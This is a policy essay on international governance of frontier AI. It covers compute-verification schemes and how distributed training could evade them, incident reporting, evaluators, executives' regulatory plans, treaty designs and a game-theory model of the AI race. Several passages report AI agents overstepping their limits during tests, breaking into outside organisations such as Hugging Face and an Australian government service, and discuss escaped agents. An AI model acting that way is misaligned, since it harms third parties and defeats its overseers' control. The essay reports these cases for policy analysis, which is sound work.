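4. **Check a sample of the work.** Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips regularly store a short digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer keeps a full record of the run. Inspectors later repeat a small part of it and see whether the fingerprints match.
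5. **Follow up.** If the numbers don't agree, inspectors visit the site or ask the owner to account for the missing chips.

Sampling saves a lot of work in the fourth step. If 1% of a country's declared chips took part in a forbidden run, inspectors who checked 300 of them at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sampling helps only with chips whose location the inspectors know.

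The time a run takes follows from a simple formula:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

Suppose one chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of an H100's top speed. Then 10,000 chips do 4 × 10¹⁸ a second, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days. With 100,000 chips, it takes about 29 days.

A developer must therefore choose between a very large site and one that has to stay hidden for most of a year. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, 100,000 chips draw 140 megawatts, about as much as 115,000 American homes. That takes a substation, large cooling units and months of construction, all of which satellites can photograph. At about $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $3 billion. A site with 10,000 chips draws 14 megawatts and looks much more like an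 ordinary data centre, though suppliers, builders and the electricity company would know something about it.

### Why the check gets weaker

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that continued for two years, a result that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP would take 1.25 × 10²⁵. The 10,000 chips would finish in 36 days instead of 290, or 1,250 chips could do the work in the original time. Faster chips would also reduce the time or the number of chips needed.

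Developers can also divide a training run between sites. In 2023 Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips train independently and exchange results only occasionally. It cut communication about 500-fold in experiments on small models. Twenty sites of 5,000 chips each would draw only 7 megawatts per site, and the meters would record much less traffic between them than in normal training. A government trying to hide a project might accept the less efficient coordination between sites.

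The same technique threatens the draft treaty's exemption for small groups of chips. One group of 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but a hundred such groups working together would need about 18 days. This helps explain the ban on research that makes verification harder, although publications on distributed training are already public.

Finally, companies have already sold millions of chips without any such register, and smugglers have moved some of them. Armed forces will also not want foreign inspectors in their computing centres. A lower limit could be broken with fewer hidden chips. A country that concealed 10,000 chips would need most of a year to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but only about three days for one of 10²⁴ FLOP.

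### Would either country accept it?

American officials worry most about losing their lead. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that American laboratories must keep it as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Trump said at the summit that he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). An equal limit would stop the country with more computing power from using its advantage. Supporters reply that the United States can negotiate the best terms while it is still ahead, and that a lead is worth little if nobody can control the resulting system. This reply is more convincing to those who think a loss of control is likely. China would object that the treaty fixed it in second place, and might ask for an end to the chip restrictions in return.

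Inspections could also leak secrets. An inspector who can repeat part of a training run may learn how a company built its model, and a complete list of data centres would help an enemy plan an attack. Governments could have the checks done inside a sealed room, on computers that both sides had examined, and release only whether the run matched the declaration. But each side would have to trust the equipment. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden ways to track or disable them. Nvidia said they did not. A monitoring device designed in only one of the two countries would raise the same suspicion, so the US and China would probably have to develop it together.

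Some people fear the inspectors more than the laboratories they would inspect. A body that decides who may train a model, interviews scientists and can recommend the use of force would have great power, and governments could use its records against political opponents or foreign competitors. Published criteria, a right of appeal and an expiry date would help. Supporters can point out that the present arrangement has few such protections, since one American official shut down two models by letter in June. That is a fair point, but a badly run treaty could extend the problem to every laboratory in the world.

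The most technical objection is that countries could cheat, since no system would find every chip. The limit could still work if it were set far enough below the dangerous level. If dangerous models took 10²⁶ FLOP and the ban began at 10²⁴, a country with 10,000 hidden chips would still need about 290 days to train one, and during that time the project might be exposed by inspectors, satellite images or an unhappy employee. But with the computation needed halving every eight months, that hundredfold margin would disappear in about four and a half years. The draft's ban on research is meant to slow that decline, but it is also the part of the agreement that inspectors would find hardest to check.

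## What a complete framework would have to cover

A limit on training, even one that inspectors could check, would address only part of what went wrong between 2021 and 2026. It would not have stopped Grok from editing photos to undress strangers, and it would not help a hacked company in Lyon recover its costs. The table lists nine functions a complete framework would need.

| Function | What it requires | Where the cases supply it | Where it is missing or weak |
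|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A published test for who is covered | EU: compute threshold plus designation. US states: compute and revenue | The June order named one company and gave no general criteria |
| Testing | Tests before release and while staff use a model internally | EU and China before release. US states also ask about internal use | In the EU and the US states, developers set their own limits on catastrophic risk |
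| Independent evaluators | Access, time and freedom to publish | The EU's AI Office can demand access. Illinois requires audits from 2028 | California and New York require no outside audit |
| Security of weights | Protection against thieves and insiders | EU and the three US states | Nothing can protect weights that a developer has published |
| Incident reporting | A clear definition, a deadline and an authority able to act | EU and the three US states | US state laws may miss an escape that injures nobody. The US-China channel has no definition |
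| Liability | Somebody whom victims can identify and sue | EU product liability, for individuals | Businesses, and victims in other countries |
| Emergency powers | Speed, published criteria and a right of appeal | The EU can recall models from its market. The June order was fast | The June order had no published criteria or hearing |
| Whistleblower protection | A safe way to reach an authority | California, Illinois and the EU | New York's frontier law |
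| Revision | Somebody with the power to update the rules | EU delegated acts, New York regulations, Chinese technical standards | California needs a new statute. The Council of Europe's convention needs every party's consent |

The EU supplies at least part of every function, though its recall powers end at its borders and it has barely used them.

### Filling the gaps

The US state laws exempt well-funded start-ups from most duties because they count only revenue. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover any developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would catch a laboratory that has no customers yet. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate large developers as organisations rather than regulate particular models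 or uses. Both approaches could miss a small company that distils a dangerous model from a larger one.

Tests of a model alone miss abilities that come from the tools around it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes how developers increasingly ask what somebody with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. A law could take the same approach, for example by requiring tests that assume an attacker with $1 million and three months, and requiring companies to repeat them when a new technique appears. To cover companies' internal use of AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes confidential quarterly reports on how far AI has automated a company's own research. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would also give companies four business days to report a material change.

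Incident reporting depends mostly on how the rules define an incident. Anthropic's framework sets a 15-day reporting deadline and counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Anthropic's own models broke into three organisations during tests, and under this definition the company would probably not have had to report any of the break-ins. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* also finds important limits in the EU's reporting duty and urges regulators to interpret it in light of its purpose. A better definition would include any unauthorised access to an outside system, even if nobody was hurt.

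Employees are often the first to know about a problem. Anthropic proposes requiring anonymous internal reporting channels and banning both retaliation and contracts that stop people from reporting to the authorities. Many AI researchers in the United States have another reason to stay silent, because an engineer on an H-1B work visa who loses a job generally has at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. A ban on retaliation helps them little if a court enforces it two years later, so a framework should also let them stay in the country while their case continues.

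Anthropic published its proposals on 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department's order shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under one of its options for emergency powers, a government agency would have to go to court to block a model. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency could impose temporary measures, but these would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them. It could act only on listed violations, not on its own view of the danger. These violations would include a missing evaluation or an assessment that found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

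That restriction would make political favouritism harder, but it would also leave the government waiting if the developer and its evaluator both missed something that an intelligence agency had found. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes involving the intelligence agencies in evaluations and making decisions to block a model temporary and reversible where possible. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, also wants options short of a shutdown, such as limiting a model to vetted organisations, as the Commerce Department eventually did with Mythos 5.

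### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have begun giving outsiders much closer access than any American law requires. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

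OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. At the recent pace of releases, a report delayed by two months could appear after the model it describes is out of date.

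Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Those examiners work for the government and have a legal right to inspect the banks' records, whereas METR's access depends on Anthropic's agreement. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether the arrangement will create meaningful oversight. The arrangement should at least help outsiders notice problems that a company would not volunteer, but the company, or a regulator who reads the report, would still have to decide whether to act on them.

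A law could make the access permanent, but it would need more evaluators. METR already works with both companies. Anthropic's framework warns of "evaluator shopping", in which a developer hires the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, with payment from a common fund. Random assignment would do little with only four or five evaluators to choose from. Illinois will let developers choose their own auditors.

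Open-weight models are even harder to cover. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) observes that once the weights are public, "there is no company for a supervisor to sit inside". Embedded evaluators could therefore help only before the weights are published.

### Five ways to keep rules current

**Delegated legislation** lets ministers or officials change details without a new statute. Britain uses it against new drugs, because chemists can slightly alter a banned molecule and sell the result legally. Since 2011, ministers have been able to ban a substance for up to a year while experts study it. They first used this power in 2012, on methoxetamine, a drug similar to ketamine. Sellers kept switching to other molecules, and in 2016 Parliament banned the supply of all psychoactive substances, with exceptions such as alcohol and caffeine. The EU could fall behind in the same way, even with its power to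 adjust its compute threshold. Delegation also moves decisions out of public view, and often only the affected companies follow them closely.

**Sunset and review clauses** make legislators reconsider a law. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 had both. Parliament voted every six months on whether to keep its temporary powers, and most of them expired after two years. But legislators can renew a law out of habit. In 2006 the US Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 expiring surveillance powers it had passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A useful law can also expire by accident. A 2015 American law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks lapsed on 30 September 2025 during a budget dispute, and Congress took six weeks to revive it.

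**Supervised trials**, often called sandboxes, let a company test a product on a small scale while a regulator watches. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one in 2016 and accepted 24 of the first 69 applicants. If a payment app fails in a trial with 500 customers, the regulator can limit the damage to them. A small trial of an AI agent is harder to contain. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test that had no customers. Officials who have spent months helping a company may also be slow to find fault with it.

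**Outcome-based duties** specify a result and leave the method open. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", and it applies to warehouse robots as easily as to the machines of its time. In 1991 New Zealand adopted performance goals for buildings, such as keeping water out. Builders used new materials, inspectors approved them without good evidence, and thousands of homes rotted. PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated in 2009 that repairs would cost NZ$11.3 billion. The danger is greater with a duty not to help terrorists make a biological weapon, because a regulator may not learn that a developer's method has failed until after an attack.

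**Licensed private regulators** can hire specialists at industry salaries and rewrite tests quickly. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by brokerage firms, can fine or expel those firms under Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervision. Delegated oversight can also fail. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's own employees approve much of the design of the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

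*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a variant in which frontier companies jointly own an insurer that would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. Because members would share one another's losses, they would have good reason to expose a careless competitor, but less reason to publicise a flaw they all have.

Industry can also influence rules before they are written. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American state bills and finds that the strictest failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law. This could be a sign of regulatory capture, or legislators may have chosen duties they knew companies could carry out.

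### The executives' plans

In the summer of 2026, the heads of three leading developers published plans for regulating their industry. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *Policy on the AI Exponential* on 10 June. Sam Altman of OpenAI set out his plan in the Financial Times on 1 July, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July.

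| | Amodei | Hassabis | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | FAA | FINRA | International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Who would test or assess | A government agency or authorised private evaluators | An industry-funded standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | An international forum led by the United States |
| Which models | Those above a compute threshold | Those above benchmark scores that the body sets | The most capable |
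| Power over a release | Government could block or reverse it | Voluntary review at first, later a condition of entering the US market | Access to models and markets depends on following the rules |

All three want the United States to lead and want outside testing of a small class of very capable models. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), they disagree mainly about whether the government should have the final word. The article presents Amodei as wanting the government to have the power to block models from the first day, but Anthropic's framework also says governments could begin with a lighter approach.

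OpenAI's federal blueprint, published eight days before Anthropic's framework, is weaker on this point. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the plan's evaluator cannot block a release, and that most of the necessary measurements and assessors do not exist yet. Google's position varied. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), by the company's president of global affairs, proposed a body to verify voluntary audits. Less than three weeks later, Hassabis suggested that passing a test could become compulsory.

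Hassabis's plan has the best method for keeping tests current. The body would replace outdated benchmarks, perhaps every quarter, and eventually write secret tests so that developers could not train for them. However, a trigger based on benchmark scores applies only once a model exists, and a developer could try to avoid it by making the model score badly.

The plan could also help with the antitrust problem of a pacing agreement, because the body could coordinate a slowdown among laboratories. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the US Supreme Court protected a stock exchange's fixed commissions from antitrust law because the SEC supervised them. An AI body would probably need a new statute for similar protection. Fortune (2026) points out that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit power to delegate to self-regulators and oversee them, and securities officials know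 little about biological weapons.

According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), most of the body's board would be independent of the companies. That would reduce the risk of regulatory capture but not remove it, since the industry would still provide most of the money. Smaller competitors also lack the lawyers and technical staff that large companies have for a complicated certification process. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which helps start-ups only until they build a model that can compete with the leading ones.

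The executives also discussed an international forum with heads of government at the G7 summit in June, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that the G7 accept the executives' offer if governments and civil society also help set the standards.

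### A treaty with protocols

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute, published a much broader design two years earlier. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose a treaty with three aims: sharing AI's benefits, reducing its global risks, and making legitimate decisions about its future. Separate protocols would contain the detailed duties. The first, on safety and security, could divide AI into four tiers:

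1. Low-risk AI needs no international rules.
2. Higher-risk AI needs a licence under common safety standards.
3. Only a joint international laboratory may develop and run very high-risk AI.
4. Nobody may develop AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safeguards exist.

A council would make political decisions, a scientific commission would advise it, and an agency would set standards and monitor compliance. Another body would settle disputes. The protocol could start with a core group of countries but should eventually apply to all countries.

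The second tier resembles what Amodei wants for the United States. The third goes much further, because companies could no longer build their most valuable models themselves. The tiers have the same weakness as red lines on abilities, because somebody would have to classify a model before training it. Sharing the benefits gives poorer countries a reason to join, and Altman's forum would also reward participants with access to models. CIGI would let countries decide together who benefits, whereas Altman's forum would leave the United States with most of the influence.

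Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that it is possible to constrain both the development and the deployment of frontier AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit. Like the executives, they emphasize outside checks. But constraints on development would apply much earlier than Hassabis's review, which would start at most 30 days before release, so these constraints could cover accidents like the Hugging Face hack.

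*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) would put the United Nations at the centre instead of the United States. The report comes from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, and its contributors include staff of Alibaba, Tencent and several Western universities. It may be easier to combine the technical parts of such plans than to agree on who should lead.

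### What one country can do alone

Any country can protect whistleblowers, set a trigger and write review dates into its laws, but its power to test models depends on where developers and their customers are. The United States and China can inspect laboratories on their own territory before anyone else uses a model. The EU can demand evidence because companies want to sell there. Uruguay has no frontier developer and a small market, so a company would lose little by refusing its demands unless Uruguay acted with other countries.

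Even the United States has limited influence over foreign developers. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* says it is unclear why these developers would seek American approval, since the only incentive Hassabis offers is access to the American market. A Chinese company that publishes its model weights may find users without that access.

A limit on development loses much of its value if only one country adopts it, but one country could adopt it before others do. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest starting with American rules and extending them abroad later. They argue that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and fewer ideas to steal. This is plausible while China is behind, but the effect would shrink as Chinese laboratories did more of their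 own research.

Governments can require good security at home, but they need other governments' cooperation when a developer keeps copies of a model in foreign data centres, because a thief who steals the weights in one country can run them in another. They also need agreements on liability, at least to recognise each other's court judgments.

Incident reporting is the easiest function to share. LawAI notes that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows EU regulators to pass information to their American counterparts. The essay *Radical Optionality* recommends that governments set up secure channels for this as soon as possible, along with the reporting duties that would supply the information. A common form and a list of contacts would be enough to start.

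One government can use emergency powers alone and still affect the whole world, as the American order did in June. An agreement could leave the decision to the developer's home country but require that country to warn others, give reasons and, where safe, let hospitals and cyber-defence teams keep their access.

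## The arguments for and against common international rules

Common rules could range from a shared form for reporting accidents to a binding limit on AI training. An argument for the first may not justify the second, so it helps to consider each argument for cooperation separately.

### Five reasons to cooperate

AI can cause harm across borders. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test, and another OpenAI model entered an Australian government service. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* lists much worse possibilities, such as a pandemic caused by a bioweapon made abroad with AI's help. The small cases are well documented, but the catastrophic ones are still predictions. Governments handle most cybercrime through national laws and police cooperation. An escaped agent is therefore a good reason to require governments to warn each other, but a weaker reason to license every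 model under one treaty.

Countries racing to develop AGI may weaken their safeguards. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safeguards to stay ahead. Supporters of the proposed ten-year moratorium on American state AI laws argued that the United States would otherwise lose to China. Most of this evidence is about what people say, and it does not show that a developer skipped a particular test because of a foreign rival. Abiri also thinks that companies and politicians use the race as an excuse. If so, they would still want light regulation even if an agreement with China removed that excuse.

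Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to wherever the rules are weakest. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the threat within days. In 2024 Meta kept some of its models out of the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, says EU rules are driving American companies away, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). But a company can easily threaten to leave without doing so, and withholding a product is not the same as moving a laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed in California under SB 53 because they need the state's engineers and investors. Moving is much easier for a "nudification" website, which needs little more than a server. A large company can also stay where it is and restrict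 a feature only where the law requires it, as X did with Grok.

Separate rules make companies pay for similar compliance work in each jurisdiction. Suppose each jurisdiction's tests and paperwork need ten specialists who cost $300,000 a year each. Complying in 20 jurisdictions would then cost $60 million a year, which is 0.3% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 60% for one that earns $100 million. The smaller company has a much stronger complaint, but the frontier laws exempt most companies of its size from their heaviest duties. Jurisdictions could also save companies much of the money by recognising each other's tests and paperwork, without adopting identical laws. Governments accept the argument for common rules where they already agree on the aim. At their June summit, for example, G7 leaders called for harmonised rules to protect children online, as Tanner and colleagues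 report.

Finally, most states are too small to test models themselves. In 2023 Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI safety institute, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London research institute Chatham House. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) forecasts that five American companies will invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI. At that rate, they spend the institute's annual budget in less than an hour. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because testing a model costs far less than building one. But most governments have no comparable institute, and a developer has little reason to open its model to a country with few customers. A shared testing body would give small countries both expertise and bargaining power. This argument has the strongest evidence of the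 five, though the evidence supports joint testing more than identical laws.

### The race as a game

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to develop AI carefully or to rush. A higher number is a better result.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A rushes | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by taking care. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by taking care. A does better by rushing in either case, and the same is true of B. So both rush and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had taken care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

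Now suppose the states sign an agreement under which inspectors have a 40% chance of catching a lone rusher, who then loses 3 as a penalty. The rusher's expected payoff is 4 − (0.4 × 3) = 2.8, which is less than 3, so each state does better by taking care as long as the other does. To deter rushing, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty only has to exceed 1, the extra a state would gain by rushing alone. With a penalty of 3, a detection rate just above one in three is enough.

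The agreement can still collapse. If both states rush, neither is likely to punish the other, and each gets 2. A state that switched to care alone would get only 1, so each needs to be confident that the other will be careful. If A thinks the probability that B will be careful is q, A can expect 1 + 2q from care and 2 + 0.8q from rushing. Care is better only if q is above about 83%.

If a state that rushes alone gets only 2.5 to begin with, the states need trust but no penalty, because each gets 3 when both are careful. Each still has to be about 67% sure that the other will be careful. Talks and inspections could provide that confidence even if nobody could impose a sanction.

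People disagree about the race to AGI largely because they assume different payoffs. Those who want to race accept the payoff of 4 in the table above. They think the first country with AGI could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate all the others, and that losing to an authoritarian state would be a disaster. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents this view in an almost identical table, then changes two of the payoffs.

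Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cut the payoff for rushing alone from 4 to 3, because a rival can steal or distil a model or sabotage a data centre before the lead becomes decisive. Abiri similarly notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cut the payoff from 2 to 1 when both sides rush, because a race raises the risk of war and of losing control of AI. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models.

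Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. With these two changes, a state that rushes does as well as a careful one if its rival is careful (3 either way) and better if its rival rushes (1 instead of 0), so a state with any doubt about its rival would still rush. That changes only if it is worse for both states to rush than to lose to a rival that rushes. People who expect rushed AI to escape everybody's control believe roughly this, and a state that shares their belief should hold back even if its rival does not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility but leave it out of their numbers, which only rank the outcomes. A calculation with detection rates would also need to include how much better or worse each outcome is than the others, which nobody knows.

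In 2025, some critics of the race narrative argued that no real AGI race had begun, partly because governments were investing little and many frontier models were open. That claim is harder to defend now that Washington has restricted China's remote use of chips and Chinese officials have discussed limiting foreign access to China's best models. But the critics' warning that talk of a race can start one has become more convincing.

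The penalty in the game could come from a threat instead of a treaty. Under a proposal called "mutual assured AI malfunction", states would sabotage any rival AI project that came close to superintelligence. States would not have to sign anything, but one might mistake an ordinary data centre for a forbidden project and start a war.

### Six objections and the replies to them

**Sovereignty.** Laws on AI affect what people may say, which decisions a machine can make about them and who is liable when it causes harm. Citizens can vote out the legislators who wrote a bad law, but not the negotiators of a treaty. Speaking for the White House, Kratsios argued in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that AI governance "must be local" because it must serve particular people. In September he told the UN Security Council that countries should make their own rules,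 according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*.

*U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reports that Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, answered a similar speech a year earlier by saying that regulation would stay in "sovereign jurisdictions". Governments also choose whether to sign a treaty, and a treaty can leave them room to differ. The main aviation convention, for example, lets a country depart from a technical standard if it notifies the others. Without common rules, a country still isn't fully in charge, as Europeans found in June when an American order cut off their access to two models. The sovereignty objection is strong for matters such as political speech and much weaker for an agent that attacks computers abroad.

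Nobody knows yet how best to regulate AI. The EU, China and the American states are experimenting with different triggers, tests and penalties, and others can copy what works. A single international rule would spread any mistake to every country and leave none with a different rule for comparison.

When countries try different laws, governments can learn from one another's experiments only if they can see the results. China does not publish chatbots' test results, and California will release only anonymised incident totals. Governments could agree to publish comparable data while keeping different laws, or set a common minimum and let each country go further. Some experiments also affect other countries. If one country lets a developer publish a dangerous model's weights, people in other countries can download them.

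**International rules are slow to negotiate.** The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, notes that many UN procedures date from "an era of telegrams". Talks on autonomous weapons took 13 years to reach the drafting stage. If AI agents' capacity doubled every seven months, the slowest rate in the UN panel's estimate, it would grow more than 250-fold during a five-year negotiation.

The slow pace of treaty negotiations is also a reason to start early and to keep technical details out of the treaty. A duty to share incident reports would still make sense after eight doublings, by which time a list of benchmarks would be out of date. This argument is weaker for a limit on development, because negotiators would have to settle the most contested numbers first.

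**Premature lock-in.** Bengio and colleagues raise the danger of entrenching a bad early measure. A treaty increases that danger because it is harder to repeal than a statute. If governments had agreed in 2023 to regulate only training computation, they would have missed much of the progress that came from reasoning models. Kratsios also warns of lost benefits, comparing AI to nuclear power, which he thinks fear held back for decades.

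A treaty can include a procedure for updating its rules. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed countries can tighten limits on chemicals already covered, and the change binds every party. Governments accepted this because they trusted the scientific assessments behind it, and AI has no equally trusted measure of danger. Still, waiting also creates lock-in, and Nawar tells governments outside the main powers that if they don't help write standards now, they will have to import standards written by others later.

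A global body that can inspect AI companies could also help authoritarian governments watch their citizens. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner says the White House associates global AI governance with mass control and an authoritarian world state. The UN convention on cybercrime, which Russia proposed in 2019 and the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, raises a more ordinary version of this fear. It requires governments to help each other collect electronic evidence of "serious" crimes, defined as those with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Human rights groups object that a government can set such a sentence for criticizing it. An AI treaty that banned "harmful information" would have the same flaw.

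Democracies can reduce this danger by keeping an agreement narrow. For example, it could cover records of whether a model helped with a pathogen, which contain no information about dissidents. If democracies stay out of the negotiations, others will write the rules, and authoritarian governments can censor chatbots at home without a treaty. The objection is a good reason to reject a broad agreement, but not to reject a duty to warn other countries about an escaped agent.

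**American leadership.** Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that on 22 September President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. A practical argument for this position is that American companies build the strongest models, so the United States can regulate them at home without giving China and Russia a say. Kratsios says more than three-quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live abroad, so good American practices would reach them anyway. He also argues that a focus on speculative risks protects large companies and leaves developing countries out. In IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), Helberg offers the alternative of "innovation sovereignty", which means that a country should be able to contribute to new technology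 without building every part of it.

The same figure can support the opposite conclusion, because most users of American AI cannot vote on American rules. Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI that other countries could adopt, and the June shutdown treated allies and rivals alike. The American position is also less absolute than it sounds in speeches. Helberg said in June that the government was discussing coordination on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes, but had not decided what to do.

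In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with Xi Jinping's position. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as open to oversight within the UN. China risks little by saying so while the United States is blocking any agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues think China could not accept checks that gave outsiders access to confidential model weights.

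### The Brussels effect

A treaty may be unnecessary if one large market's rules spread by themselves. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect". A company that wants to sell in the EU has to follow EU rules, and it often applies them worldwide because making one version is cheaper than making two. For example, the EU required new phones to use a USB-C charging port from the end of 2024, and Apple changed its iPhones everywhere.

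EU rules on AI are likely to spread further when they concern how a company builds and tests a model. A developer trains a model once, so a safety test or a refusal built in during training reaches users in Kenya as well as in Germany. But if a filter is added to the service, the company can turn it off outside Europe.

Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in March that the effect "has yet to materialize" in AI. They note that many likely imitators have turned to softer rules or to direct deals with the United States and China. Canada has replaced its plan for a comprehensive AI law with narrower laws, domestic AI capacity and coalitions on particular issues, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026). South Korea, by contrast, has had an AI law in force since January, with a "high-impact" category similar to the EU's high-risk one.

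The verdict fits legislation better than companies' behaviour. Most of the leading American developers signed the EU's Code of Practice, and they sell the same models in other countries. The Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August, after Wilkinson and colleagues wrote. But the EU has since postponed its duties for high-risk systems, which makes them less attractive for other countries to copy. Countries that receive EU rules through companies' products also have no vote on them.

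### Clubs of willing states

A smaller group can agree faster than 193 countries. In a 2026 paper on his website, the former British foreign secretary William Hague recommends "plurilateral" networks and quotes Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, on building coalitions issue by issue.

The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, is a good example of how a small group of countries can spread common rules. The G7 founded it in 1989 with 16 members. Its recommendations are not legally binding, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to them, partly because banks avoid countries on its blacklist. An AI club would need an equally strong incentive, such as barring models from its members' markets unless they had been independently tested. The 21 countries that signed September's call for control of frontier AI have many rich customers, so they could try this without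 the United States or China. They would have much less influence over a model that a laboratory used only internally.

Rival clubs could make it harder for countries to join a safety club. Pax Silica, an American-led group of 24 signatories, works to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other parts of the AI industry. According to Brookings, a draft State Department letter reported by Reuters in August said that Pax Silica members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. The apparent target was China's World AI Cooperation Organisation, but the wording could also cover a safety club. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

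### A partnership of middle powers

Middle powers are countries such as Japan, Canada and Sweden, which have advanced economies but cannot match the United States or China in AI. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, argues that they should build frontier models together. Access to an American model gives Sweden no say in how the developer trains it or how fast the developer builds the next one. New distributed training methods could let data centres in several countries train a single model.

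However, Europe has only about a tenth as much computing power for AI as the United States, and nobody has shown that the newest of these methods work at the scale of the largest models. Brookings recommends a smaller shared effort in robotics and critical infrastructure. Even that would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds could provide tens of billions.

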